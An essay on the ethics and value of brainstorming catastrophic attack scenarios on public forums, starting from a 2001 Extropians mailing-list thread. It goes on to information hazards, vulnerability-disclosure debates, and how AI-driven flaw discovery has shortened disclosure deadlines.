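# Discussing catastrophic-harm scenarios on public mailing lists: the value and ethics of worst-case brainstorming

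## The 2001 argument on the Extropians mailing list

People who work on catastrophic risk, the risk of events that could kill vast numbers of people or wreck a society, have to think about how such events could happen, including how someone could cause one on purpose. An *attack scenario* is a description of how someone could deliberately cause mass harm. *Worst-case brainstorming* is deliberately thinking up attack scenarios or other catastrophes, alone or in a group. Since the 1990s people have done a lot of it on *public lists*, the mailing lists and forums that anyone can join or read and that usually keep a permanent, searchable archive. Supporters say that it lets people prepare, while opponents say that it gives attackers ideas. Some also object that planning horrors is bad for the people who do it. Much of this dispute already appears in a short exchange on one such list, the Extropians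 mailing list, between 26 and 29 September 2001.

### The thread

On 26 September, fifteen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, a member named Spike Jones told the list that he had thought of "a most dreadful thing the terrorists could do with very little money". He estimated that every thousand dollars the attackers spent would cost their victims a billion, and that the attackers might well survive. He did not describe the attack. He asked whether posting it might give terrorists an idea they had not already had, or would protect people by "alerting the good guys", and whether federal agents would visit him.

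In the subject line, "1e6 advantage to the terrorists", "1e6" is a programmer's way of writing a million, here meaning a million to one. Jones had arrived at the figure in a post of 22 September, after another member argued that missile defence gave the attacker a financial advantage of 100 to 1. Jones thought an advanced society could tolerate that ratio, but he suspected, without offering any costing, that it was closer to a million for some vulnerable infrastructure.

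Adrian Tymes (2001) replied within three hours. He acknowledged some danger but called the odds against it "astronomical", and asked whether Jones avoided flying because a plane might not arrive. His main argument came from computer security, where "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing about a flaw, is poorly regarded. He wrote that public discussion gets security holes closed, and that attackers learn little about finding open holes from studying patched ones, so defenders gain far more in the long run.

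About an hour later, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the opposite advice. He saw very little risk that posting the idea would bring a visit from the authorities or tell terrorists anything new, but wrote, "I still say don't do it". He still regretted having once posted a weapons idea of his own just to win an argument, though he doubted that it had changed history. He advised Jones to find one person with a realistic chance of passing the idea to the right people, and to tell only that person. But if individuals could guard against the danger themselves, for instance by leaving a large city, he thought Jones should "by all means post it".

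Anders Sandberg (2001), writing from Stockholm, thought it was generally a good idea to come up with dreadful scenarios to make sure they don't happen, but that one should be careful about the audience. He doubted that bin Laden subscribed to the list ("too high noise level") and quoted another member's maxim, "Don't share your brain with terrorists", adding that one should share it with others. He worried more than Yudkowsky about the police, because he had seen a report that a new antiterrorist proposal treated "giving advice to terrorists" as terrorism. He imagined one person mentioning a public fact, a second remarking on what an attacker could do with it, and a third doing it, and asked whether the first person was a terrorist, and whether the newspaper that printed the fact was one too.

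By the next afternoon, members were discussing whom to tell. One feared that a member of Congress would give up the source's name as soon as the FBI asked. Lee Daniel Crocker (2001) saw no problem with going public. He argued that if one person on the list could think of the attack, so could "hundreds of others, some of whom are bad guys", and that there were already so many known ways of doing great damage that one more would change little. He would go straight to the press, where a reporter could shield the source. He thought an official might lock the warning in a cabinet and ignore it, which would make the idea more dangerous.

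Yudkowsky replied twenty minutes later. "I honestly think this is irresponsible," he wrote. "Terrorists are not as creative as Extropians." He argued that terrorists might think a lot about the problem, but only in conventional ways, and that the list should not lend them its creativity. This was a stronger claim than he had made the night before, when he rated the chance of telling terrorists something new as very small.

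Samantha Atkins (2001) replied on 29 September that discussing an idea openly makes it more likely that someone creative will find a way to guard against it. She argued that a group that becomes afraid to discuss threats loses "some of our collective intelligence" and its ability to add to defences. She did not want the threat of terrorism to restrict discussion on the list.

None of these six replies describes the attack, so readers of the thread cannot tell whose guess was right. The argument did not stop Jones from posting another dark thought experiment two weeks later, this time about motive. He asked which kinds of people would set off a certain large disruption if they could do it with one keystroke and never face blame, and he suggested that they might make up more than half of humanity.

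### The list, its readers and its archive

Sandberg's joke about bin Laden depends on who could read the list, which had changed over the years. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of human biology, and most of the early ones were libertarians. They gathered around the Extropy Institute in California and its president, Max More. Crocker and Atkins were arguing from something close to the group's principles. In his statement of those principles, which Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* reprints in part, More wrote that "coercively suppressing bad ideas can be as dangerous as the bad ideas themselves".

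More recalled that the list began in 1991 or 1992. At first, only paying members could join, and they could not copy posts to anyone else, as a member recalled in an exchange with Yudkowsky (1999). The policy ended in 1996, and from then on posts went into a public archive. "The list has always been private, but now it's not," More (1996) explained that August. The old rule was partly meant to let members speak without their employers finding out. More agreed with a subscriber who thought that an anonymous account protected people better than trusting every other subscriber to be discreet.

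The list's index for one month, August 2000, shows 1,633 messages. The public archive up to 2003 holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post that introduces a tool for searching it. Members included the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cryptographer Hal Finney and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Julian Assange, later the founder of WikiLeaks, mostly read the list but occasionally posted, and in February 2000 he asked whether a filtered version existed. More writes in the Roots of Progress newsletter that the novelist Charles Stross said he got the many ideas in his novel *Accelerando* from years of reading the list. Stross is a harmless example of the kind of reader Yudkowsky feared, one who reads silently and uses other people's ideas.

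The volume of unrelated messages gave some protection in 2001, because an attacker would have had to read through thousands of posts about cryonics and space colonies, but that protection could not last. The new tool sorts 256,000 messages from the list and its successor, covering twenty years, into labelled clusters by subject. Anyone deciding whether to post an attack scenario to a permanently archived list is also deciding whether to make it available to every later reader, including those with far better search tools.

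The archive also matters because several people in it went on to build the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Sandberg joined the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom wrote the paper that gave the field its vocabulary for dangerous knowledge, and he thanked Sandberg and Hanson in it. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows one member moving from the Extropians to SL4, a later mailing list, and then to LessWrong, the discussion site of the rationalist movement. *A double feature on the extropians*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the group with a strong influence on both rationalists and effective altruists. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More debated online in January 2026 whether advanced AI would kill everyone. So these people brought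 the habits they had formed about speaking freely, or holding back, into institutions that now deal with catastrophe professionally.

### Information hazards

In 2001, the list's members had no common terms for what worried them. Ten years later, in *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by what spreads. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification, because a suitably prepared person can work out the rest. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people towards a particularly potent idea or piece of data that is already "known".

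If Jones's idea was sound, it was an idea hazard. The definition covers only truths, so an unsound idea would not qualify. Crocker replied that the world already contains plenty of known methods, which is a fair answer to an idea hazard but a poor one to an attention hazard. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search among countless ways of doing harm, most of them unpromising, and that anyone who points out the potent ones shortens the search. The better defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. On this view, a long list of known methods is a reason not to reveal which of them is best.

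Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Jones's question created a somewhat similar problem, since Jones revealed in public that a cheap and devastating attack existed without giving defenders anything they could use. Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious these hazards are. He thought it possible that the study of existential risk does more harm than good, but added that "one likes to believe" the opposite.

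### The comparison underneath the thread

Jones's first two questions amount to a comparison of two products. On one side stands the chance that a capable attacker learns the idea from the post and uses it, multiplied by the harm the attack would do. On the other stands the chance that a defender acts because of the post, multiplied by the harm this averts. Posting is worthwhile, as far as security goes, when the second product is larger:

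(chance a defender acts × harm averted) > (chance an attacker gains × harm done)

Both chances measure only the difference the post makes, so the right-hand side excludes attackers who would have had the idea anyway, and the left-hand side excludes defenders who already knew of the danger.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the attack would do $1 billion of damage, that there is a 2 per cent chance somebody carries it out even if Jones says nothing, and that a good defence would stop three in four such attempts. If a defender acts, the expected harm averted is 0.02 × 0.75 × $1 billion, or $15 million. If the post has a one in ten chance of moving a defender to act, its expected benefit is $1.5 million. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of causing an attack that would not otherwise have happened, its expected cost is $1 million, and Jones should post. But if the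 chance of causing an attack is one in five hundred, the expected cost is $2 million, and Jones should keep quiet. Nobody on the list could tell a one in a thousand chance from a one in five hundred chance.

The same invented figures can take in Yudkowsky's suggestion of telling one well-placed person, which leaves a small chance of a leak:

| Choice (all figures invented) | Chance an attacker gains | Expected harm added | Chance a defender acts | Expected harm averted | Net benefit |
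|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 1 in 1,000 | $1.00m | 1 in 10 | $1.50m | +$0.50m |
| Post, attacker's chance doubled | 1 in 500 | $2.00m | 1 in 10 | $1.50m | −$0.50m |
| Tell one official, who may act | 1 in 20,000 | $0.05m | 1 in 20 | $0.75m | +$0.70m |
| Tell one official, who probably files it away | 1 in 20,000 | $0.05m | 1 in 100 | $0.15m | +$0.10m |

Telling the right official can be better than posting publicly, even when posting is better than staying silent. The last row of the table shows the case of Crocker's locked cabinet. If Crocker was right about officials, the press was the better choice under the first set of estimates.

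Crocker and Yudkowsky quarrelled so sharply partly because they disagreed about how readily attackers think of such things for themselves. If they do so readily, the post teaches them little, and a warning is worth more because an attack is likelier to come anyway. If the chance of an attack without the post is 10 per cent instead of 2, and the chance that the post causes one is 1 in 10,000, posting comes out ahead by $7.4 million. If attackers are as unimaginative as Yudkowsky supposed, and the two chances are 0.5 per cent and 1 in 200, posting loses $4.6 million. The only evidence from an actual attacker is ambiguous. *Causing Terror on the Cheap*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes bin Laden's boast in October 2004 that "every dollar of al Qaeda defeated a million dollars", which is exactly Jones's ratio. Al-Qaeda clearly reckoned in such terms without help from the Extropians,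 but a boast about an attack already carried out does not show that it would have thought of the one Jones had in mind.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, break the two chances down further. They ask whether publishing AI research reduces its misuse, but most of their factors apply to any dangerous idea. For the attacker, they consider whether he would discover the knowledge himself or get it from other attackers, whether he reads and understands such material, and how much else he needs before he can use it. A publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe would disagree with Crocker's remark that one more method changes little. They say an author who reasons that a publication adds only a small increment, or that somebody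 else will soon publish it, should ask what decision he would want the whole field to follow.

For defenders, much depends on whether an effective remedy exists and how hard it is to spread, and Tymes's argument is weakest on this point. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, since programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. But weaknesses in physical things can be harder to fix. They cite a weakness in a common type of lock, published in 2003, for which the researcher himself knew of no simple and fully effective cure short of replacing the system. As far as his earlier post shows, Jones was talking about physical infrastructure, so the rule for software cannot simply be applied to his case. The difficulty of spreading a remedy also explains Yudkowsky's exception, because a fix that one agency can apply requires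 telling only that agency, while a public warning is the only way to reach thousands of people who must each take their own precautions.

Governments face Jones's question on a larger scale. Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel studied when officials should release information that terrorists might use. They concluded, in Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, that it depends on how likely the attackers are to have the knowledge already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010), Shapiro and Siegel complain that the usual official answer, that sharing is dangerous, is incomplete and has led governments to withhold too much. *Strictly Confidential*, from CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, makes a point close to Atkins's, that officials who restrict information cut themselves off from outside scientists and engineers, who are often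 far better at identifying threats.

A recent mathematical result favours Yudkowsky's side of that argument, at least in principle. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models an AI adviser that knows a fact relevant to both an attacker and a defender. It proves that in some contests telling only the defender strictly helps him, while no advice that both sides can hear helps him. In another of its examples, revealing part of the information raises the defender's average payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, but revealing everything leaves it at 1/2. These proofs show that such contests exist, but not that Jones was in one. They do refute any general rule that whatever helps a defender in private must also help him in public. However, a private warning helps only as much as the head start it provides. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to release AI systems, that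 benefit depends on how many defenders the early access reaches, whether they use it, and how soon attackers find a substitute.

The estimates also change over time. Participants in the January 2026 debate brought up "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a quip that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. If the quip is even partly right, more people each year can use an idea they could not have invented, and a post that was safe when it was written may later become dangerous.

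### The cost to those who take part

Jones's third question, about the visit from federal agents, concerns a harm that the sum above leaves out. A post can hurt its author and the list even if no attacker ever reads it. Bostrom names several such harms in his catalogue. In a *knowing-too-much hazard*, possessing information makes a person a target or an object of dislike, which is what Jones feared from the police. A *signalling hazard* comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example is a subject that attracts crackpots, so able scholars avoid it to protect their reputations and important work goes undone. In a *mindset hazard*, exposure to certain kinds of information changes a person's basic attitude for the worse.

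The list had reason to think about its reputation. In January 2002 a member asked how another's conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks would affect the opinion that "intelligent respectable people" had of Extropians, and was disturbed at having to ask. That dispute was about a foolish theory, not an attack scenario, but outsiders read both in the same archive. Robert Bradbury's September 2001 post on genocide as an answer to terrorism had already tested how much the members would tolerate, and in 2002 they quarrelled over censorship.

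A post to a public mailing list can cause trouble for its author decades later. In 1999, Yudkowsky briefly believed that nobody had kept the list's early posts and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him to relax, because More had practically all of them. In January 2023, Bostrom wrote in *Apology for an Old Email* that the best thing would probably have been for all those words to be "buried and forgotten". He had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and he published and repudiated a racially offensive message he had sent to the list 26 years earlier. Oxford University investigated and reported in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. The message had nothing to do with attack scenarios, but a scenario that somebody later carried out would presumably cause its author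 more trouble.

This third cost counts against posting, as the harm from attackers does, and in the invented example anything above half a million dollars would cancel the case for posting. But it is hard to put in dollars, and the person who bears it is not the one who benefits: Jones would have borne it himself, while a successful warning would have helped strangers who never heard of him. A cautious member may therefore stay silent when the public would gain from his speaking. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would become public. Atkins feared something similar for the list. Despite his catalogue of harms, Bostrom thought that perhaps the strongest reason for refusing to restrict speech at all was itself an information hazard, the danger that exceptions made for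 good reasons would wear away the habit of telling the truth.

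## The case for discussing attack scenarios openly

In 2001, Crocker, Atkins and Tymes each gave Jones a different reason for speaking openly, and later writers have developed all three. One is that ideas for attacks are plentiful but carrying them out is hard. Another is that far more defenders than attackers read any public forum. Tymes's reason, drawn from computer security, was that secrecy keeps weaknesses from being fixed. The first reason can show only that a post does little harm. Any benefit has to come from readers who would prevent an attack, or from fixes that publicity forces.

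### Ideas are plentiful and execution is hard

On 1 April 2006, Bruce Schneier invited readers of his blog to invent terrorist attacks (*Announcing: Movie-Plot Threat Contest*, Schneier 2006). He was mocking what he called "movie-plot threats", fears of terrorism based on very specific attack scenarios. He joked that if Americans were going to worry about unlikely attacks, the attacks should be exciting. He granted that such plots scare people, but thought it "just silly to build national security policy around them".

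Schneier's *Movie Plot Threat Contest: Status Report* repeated the rules three weeks later. Entrants had to submit the most unlikely attack that was still plausible, carried out by 20 to 30 unskilled attackers with about $500,000 to spend. The more grandiose the goal, the better. For the second contest, in 2007, entrants had to invent a plot that would force airport security to ban an ordinary object. Schneier (2007) explained that the purpose was "absurd humor", but he also hoped to make the point that security measures do not make anyone safer if they depend on correctly guessing the terrorists' next move.

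Schneier's first contest drew 892 comments, which he printed on 195 double-sided pages and bound under the title "The Big Book of Terrorist Plots". He almost didn't want to choose a winner, because he thought the point was the whole list.

Some people e-mailed Schneier to accuse him of helping terrorists by giving them ideas. He replied that the contest had shown that good terrorist ideas are "a dime a dozen". "Anyone can figure out how ..." he wrote. "The hard part is execution." Some of the plots needed very little skill or equipment, yet nobody had attacked the United States since 2001. He concluded that recruiting, coordinating and carrying out a plan must be harder than most people think. When Slate interviewed him the next year for Seguin's *Killer Ideas* (2007), he was more contemptuous of the accusation and said that nobody becomes safer "by pretending the bad guys don't know" familiar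 dangers.

The contest is good evidence that attack ideas are common. Schneier could sort the non-comic plots he had received by late April into three broad categories, so people working separately had kept arriving at similar ideas, and attackers presumably would too. The contest is weaker evidence that no idea is worth hiding. Schneier told Seguin that feasibility was "not required", so the number of entries is a poor guide to how many would work. Other people had written to him with ideas they thought too terrifying to post, and some wouldn't tell even him, so the list left out the ideas that most worried their inventors. He also asked readers which scenarios they found most realistic or effective. Such sorting creates what Bostrom later called an attention hazard, though this contest probably sorted the ideas badly because it rewarded entertainment.

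A contest among blog readers cannot settle whether attackers lack ability more than ideas. Even if Schneier was right that they do, this would support only his claim that the contest was harmless. He did not think the plots would help anyone plan a defence.

### More defenders than attackers are reading

Steven Levitt, an economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, argued that discussing attack scenarios publicly could help people fighting terror plan for them in advance. In August 2007, he published a post on his *New York Times* blog called "If You Were a Terrorist, How Would You Attack?" He described a scenario that he credited to his father and asked readers for better ones. Schneier (2007), in *New York Times Movie-Plot Threat Contest*, quoted Levitt's justification. Levitt wrote that posting ideas could be "a form of public service" because he presumed that "a lot more folks who oppose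 and fight terror read this blog" than terrorists do.

Readers had posted just under 600 comments by the next afternoon, according to TechNewsWorld's *NYT Blogger Brings Open Source Mindset to War on Terror*. Many proposed plots, while others attacked Levitt, and one begged him to take down "this how-to guide for terrorists". Levitt wrote in his second post, *Terrorism, Part II*, that he had not received so much hate mail since his research on abortion and crime made the news almost a decade earlier, and that the people writing to him couldn't decide whether he was "a moron, a traitor, or both". He answered that terrorists presumably spend their days brainstorming and can choose from "a virtually infinite array of incredibly simple strategies".

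Not every terrorist fits that description. Lead and Gold's *Open source training tips for terrorists* (2007) quotes the critic Gabriel Schoenfeld on Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit who struggled at flight school in Minnesota. Schoenfeld thought such a man "might have only needed scant prompting" to find an easier way of serving al-Qaeda. If so, Moussaoui would belong in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use an idea but wouldn't come up with it.

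Levitt's headcount argument still has some force, as the invented figures from Jones's case show. In that case, a defender who acted averted an expected $15 million of harm, and an attacker who gained the idea did $1 billion of damage. Suppose a post reaches one attacker and 1,000 people whose work is to prevent attacks. It does more good than harm if each defender is more than one-fifteenth as likely to act on it as the attacker is (1,000 × $15 million is fifteen times $1 billion). However, most defenders have no authority over the weakness and would have to persuade someone who does, while an attacker needs nobody's permission. If only ten of the thousand have that authority, each of them must be nearly seven times as likely to act as the attacker.

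Two of Levitt's own statements weaken his case. He told TechNewsWorld that the ideas were probably "old-hat" to the people fighting terror as well. When angry readers demanded to know how to stop such attacks, he wrote of low-grade, low-tech terror that "we are powerless to stop it". If he was right on both points, his scenarios did not help defenders plan.

Voters may still benefit from open discussion. Levitt guessed that the threat was not very great and that the United States was overspending on it, because officials face more pressure to look as if they are stopping terrorism than to stop it. People who know how many simple attacks are possible, and how few happen, can judge that spending better. Levitt also suggested that CIA employees protect themselves by writing so many reports on possible attacks that nobody follows them up. If so, a private warning to an official may not be followed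 up either.

Herbert Strauss, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechNewsWorld that an online exchange of such ideas could become risky if somebody posted a little-known weakness and terrorists read about it before the government could act. Computer security researchers had been arguing about that situation for years.

### Secrecy protects weaknesses from repair

*Full disclosure* means publishing the details of a security flaw to everyone at once, including attackers. In October 2001, a few weeks after Jones's question, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called the practice "information anarchy" and asked researchers to keep such details to themselves. Schneier (2001) joined the debate in November with *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, and made a longer case for publishing in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007).

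Schneier argues that a flaw mostly hurts the people who use the software, so the company that sold it has little reason to pay for a repair while the public doesn't know about it. By his account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue if they published. When researchers then announced flaws but held back the details, companies called the flaws "theoretical" and still ignored them. Companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. If attack scenarios work the same way, Jones chose the approach least likely to get anything repaired, since he announced a weakness that anyone could dismiss.

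Software companies and some researchers then devised a compromise they called responsible disclosure. Under this approach, now usually called *coordinated disclosure*, researchers first tell those who can fix a flaw and later tell the public. Schneier thought it was a good idea, but only as long as researchers could still threaten to publish. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, included that threat in each report it sent to a vendor, stating that it would publish the details in 90 days whether or not the flaw was fixed. If the vendor released a fix sooner, the team published 30 days after the fix to give users time to install it.

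Researchers also argued about the risk of running open lists that attackers could read. In November 2001 a member of Incidents, a public list about security breaches, worried that "malicious individuals" could look there for easy targets, because nobody checked subscribers' backgrounds or made them sign anything. Dan Ellis (2001), of the research organisation MITRE, replied that this was "perfectly analogous to the debate on full disclosure" and asked whether anyone had a new argument. The analogy is not quite perfect, because a person who asks a public list for help with an infection puts no pressure on a vendor. He also reveals that his own machines are vulnerable, so the person who takes the risk is the one who gets the help.

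In October 2014, details of a serious flaw in web encryption leaked before the planned announcement. A member of oss-security, an open list about flaws in open-source software, suggested that people shouldn't post such information there even after a leak. In *list policy*, the moderator, Solar Designer (2014), called this "ridiculous". He approved every suitable message about the flaw without delay, including this one. The list's guidelines did ask members not to send fully working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in), but he didn't enforce that rule and had been tempted to delete it. Flaws that were still secret could go to a separate list for at most two weeks. His position is easy to defend after a leak, because attackers may already have the details, and withholding them mainly keeps them from the people who have to protect their systems.

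### How AI has shortened the deadlines

Coordinated disclosure works only if attackers don't find the flaw during the time the vendor is given to fix it. Attackers are now much more likely to find it in that time because AI systems can search for flaws, and the people who set disclosure deadlines have changed them.

Project Zero made a small first change in July 2025. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publicly name the vendor and the product and say when the deadline expired. Google's AI-based flaw-finding project, Big Sleep, joined the trial. Like the researchers in Schneier's history, the team now announced flaws without their details, but vendors would have trouble dismissing a flaw as theoretical because the details had a publication date.

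By November 2026, Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that attackers were also finding flaws faster, and that several parties were now more likely to discover the same one. The team therefore dropped the extra 30 days and now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic gave the same reason, that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

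The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on the chance of rediscovery. In a hypothetical case where someone hostile has a 2 per cent chance each month of finding the flaw independently, the risk over three months is about 6 per cent, which may be worth accepting for an orderly repair. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the risk over three months is about 49 per cent. Cutting the period to one month lowers it to 20 per cent, but this helps only if the vendor can finish the repair in that time.

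Vendors that Project Zero consulted said that some companies were not equipped to meet a much shorter deadline immediately. They warned that an abrupt change could expose unfixed flaws to attackers, draw effort away from worse flaws that had no deadline, and lead some companies to stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero therefore shortened its deadline in stages. Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about what should happen after a flaw is fixed. Anthropic still waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can install the fix. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the delay gives users "a false sense of secrecy".

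Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of software flaws. In May 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure, reported that one AI model, available only to selected organisations, had found thousands of unknown flaws, of which more than 99 per cent were still unpatched. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, of which 629, or about one in eight, were confirmed as patched. Some maintainers had presumably had little time to respond. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can absorb them. Melissa Hathaway, in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), called for coordinating patches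 on a large scale and investing in automated repair.

The case for openness depends on two claims, that attackers will find a weakness anyway and that telling people about it gets it fixed in time. AI has made the first claim more plausible and the second less plausible.

### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Schneier wrote in 2007 that the moral of full disclosure was "very general" and applied to airport security and counterterrorism as well as software. The case for open brainstorming depends on this claim, which is the weakest step in the argument.

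The law professor Peter Swire wanted to know how computer experts could say that there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted disclosures by how much they help each side:

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
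| Helps defenders little | Public domain | Military |

Schneier's reply that ideas are "a dime a dozen" implies that attack scenarios are already public, so publishing them does little harm and little good. For publishing them to be a public service, as Levitt suggests, they would have to be more like open source, where publishing does more good.

Swire argued that secrecy is more useful for protecting physical targets than computers, largely because attackers get fewer attempts at physical targets. A hacker can easily probe a firewall or a copy of a popular program again and again and learn from every failure, so its flaws don't stay secret for long. Someone who attacks a city may get only one attempt, and a failed one alerts the defenders, so a weakness there can stay hidden for longer.

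Swire presented the paper on the Full Disclosure mailing list, where Dave Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, dismissed it as "academic fluff". Aitel objected most to analogies between physical and computer security, asking "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" He was arguing against applying lessons from the physical world to computer security, but if such analogies fail, Schneier cannot apply the lesson of software to airports either.

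The time needed for a repair matters even more. Software companies can often patch a flaw quickly, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, but a vaccine or treatment takes months or years to develop, test and distribute. Cities take decades to rebuild their infrastructure. A food supply has thousands of owners, and usually no single company that bad publicity could pressure into fixing a flaw. Computer security allows more time for slow repairs. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure, and Project Zero made rare exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Anyone who follows this practice would give the people responsible for a city a long private warning before publishing anything.

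A slow repair is also a reason to start early, though. Large public works need money, laws and voters' support, and nobody can win these with a secret warning. Someone who wanted to build small local systems for power, water and food asked how he could gather support for them without discussing the risks they were meant to reduce. He added that the effects of staying silent can be as irreversible as those of speaking. For example, if someone had persuaded the designers of the programming language C to make it safer at the start, programmers would not have inherited so much insecure code.

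### Turchin's compromise

He made these points in the discussion under a forum post by Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk. Turchin proposed that strategic discussion of catastrophes should be public but dangerous technical knowledge should not be published. People could then argue about which dangers exist, how they compare and how much to spend on them without explaining how to cause them.

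Turchin values a public statement as V = ΔI − ΔIH, where ΔI is the increase in humanity's chance of survival because people prepare better, and ΔIH is the increase in the chance of catastrophe because bad actors learn something. Jones makes the same comparison in dollars instead of the probability of human extinction. A post that inspired an ordinary terrorist attack would barely lower V, so the formula suits debates about extinction better than it suits Jones's case.

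Turchin draws the line at technical detail mainly because defenders and attackers need different information. Defenders need a full list of dangers, since they can't prepare for one they haven't thought of, while an attacker needs only the technical knowledge to bring about one. Publishing a list of dangers therefore helps defenders more than attackers, whereas publishing instructions does the opposite. Turchin also thinks that separate secret groups could not compare the risks they study. He believes people already overrate the danger from asteroids, which they discuss freely, and underrate biological risks, which they discuss less. A secret network would also exclude some people, which would harm the community.

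He also argues that amateurs overestimate how dangerous their ideas are. If someone with no training in a field thinks of a risk in a day, experts have probably already thought of it and consider it trivial. A person working from Wikipedia is unlikely to outdo a rogue state's secret service. This suggests that open discussion would give secret services little help, but it is less reassuring about someone like Moussaoui, who was not an expert.

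Turchin's practical advice is more cautious than his slogan. He advises anyone with a possibly hazardous idea to check whether it has already been published, and then to ask a respected scientist privately whether it is dangerous. He says those who do publish should avoid sensational language and include ways to overcome the risk.

The compromise works only if people can separate the strategy from the details and keep the details secret. In *Securing Medical Research* (2012), which discusses two disputed papers on bird flu, Schneier doubted that people could keep the details secret. He argued from the history of cryptography that deleting technical details does not work, partly because nobody can secure the computers that hold them. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis questioned whether separating strategy from details would help, because the general idea may be the hard part, and an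 attacker who has it may find the details easy.

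## The case for keeping attack ideas off public lists

Lewis's objection to Turchin is part of a wider case against public worst-case brainstorming, made mostly by people who work on biological threats. They argue that well-meaning experts are often more inventive than attackers, that nobody can take back a published idea, and that many biological weaknesses have no fix.

Yudkowsky said in 2001 that terrorists were less creative than the people on his list. In *Bioinfohazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish add that biosecurity researchers probably far outnumber would-be bioterrorists, so researchers will come up with many more ideas. Levitt used a similar headcount to argue for openness, but he counted the people who read an idea rather than those who might think of one. If most ideas start with defenders, a defender who publishes one is often telling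 attackers something new.

Lewis pointed out that it is much easier to publish a secret than to make a published idea secret again. Someone who keeps an idea private today can still publish it next year.

In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for newcomers on an introductory biosecurity course, Bakerlee and Alexanian say that a specific weakness in a biological system will often be "vastly harder" to patch than a software flaw. They still expect that it will sometimes be right to tell a few people who could develop countermeasures.

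### Why openness and secrecy are not a single scale

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues object to the usual framing of the problem as a search for a balance between the benefits of openness and those of secrecy. Sandberg, a co-author, had told Jones in 2001 to be careful about his audience.

How dangerous a piece of information is depends on who might use it. Even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. The same biological fact may therefore be hazardous if a rogue state learns it but harmless if a lone terrorist does. Attackers also differ in what they can discover for themselves. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, publishing an easily discovered idea does little harm, because they probably have it already. If they are numerous and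 unsophisticated, many of them may never find even an easy idea on their own. Crocker and Yudkowsky could therefore both have been right, each about a different kind of attacker.

Lewis and colleagues also argue that both openness and secrecy can backfire. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. But secrecy can hamper the response to an emergency, and it leaves careless scientists unaware of a danger. A late attempt at secrecy may be the worst choice because it can show attackers which ideas are valuable, a risk Bostrom also warned about.

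Sometimes two threats call for opposite policies. Publishing details of a dangerous flu strain might help someone make it, but withholding them also keeps them from people who watch for such strains in nature, so no single level of openness protects against both threats.

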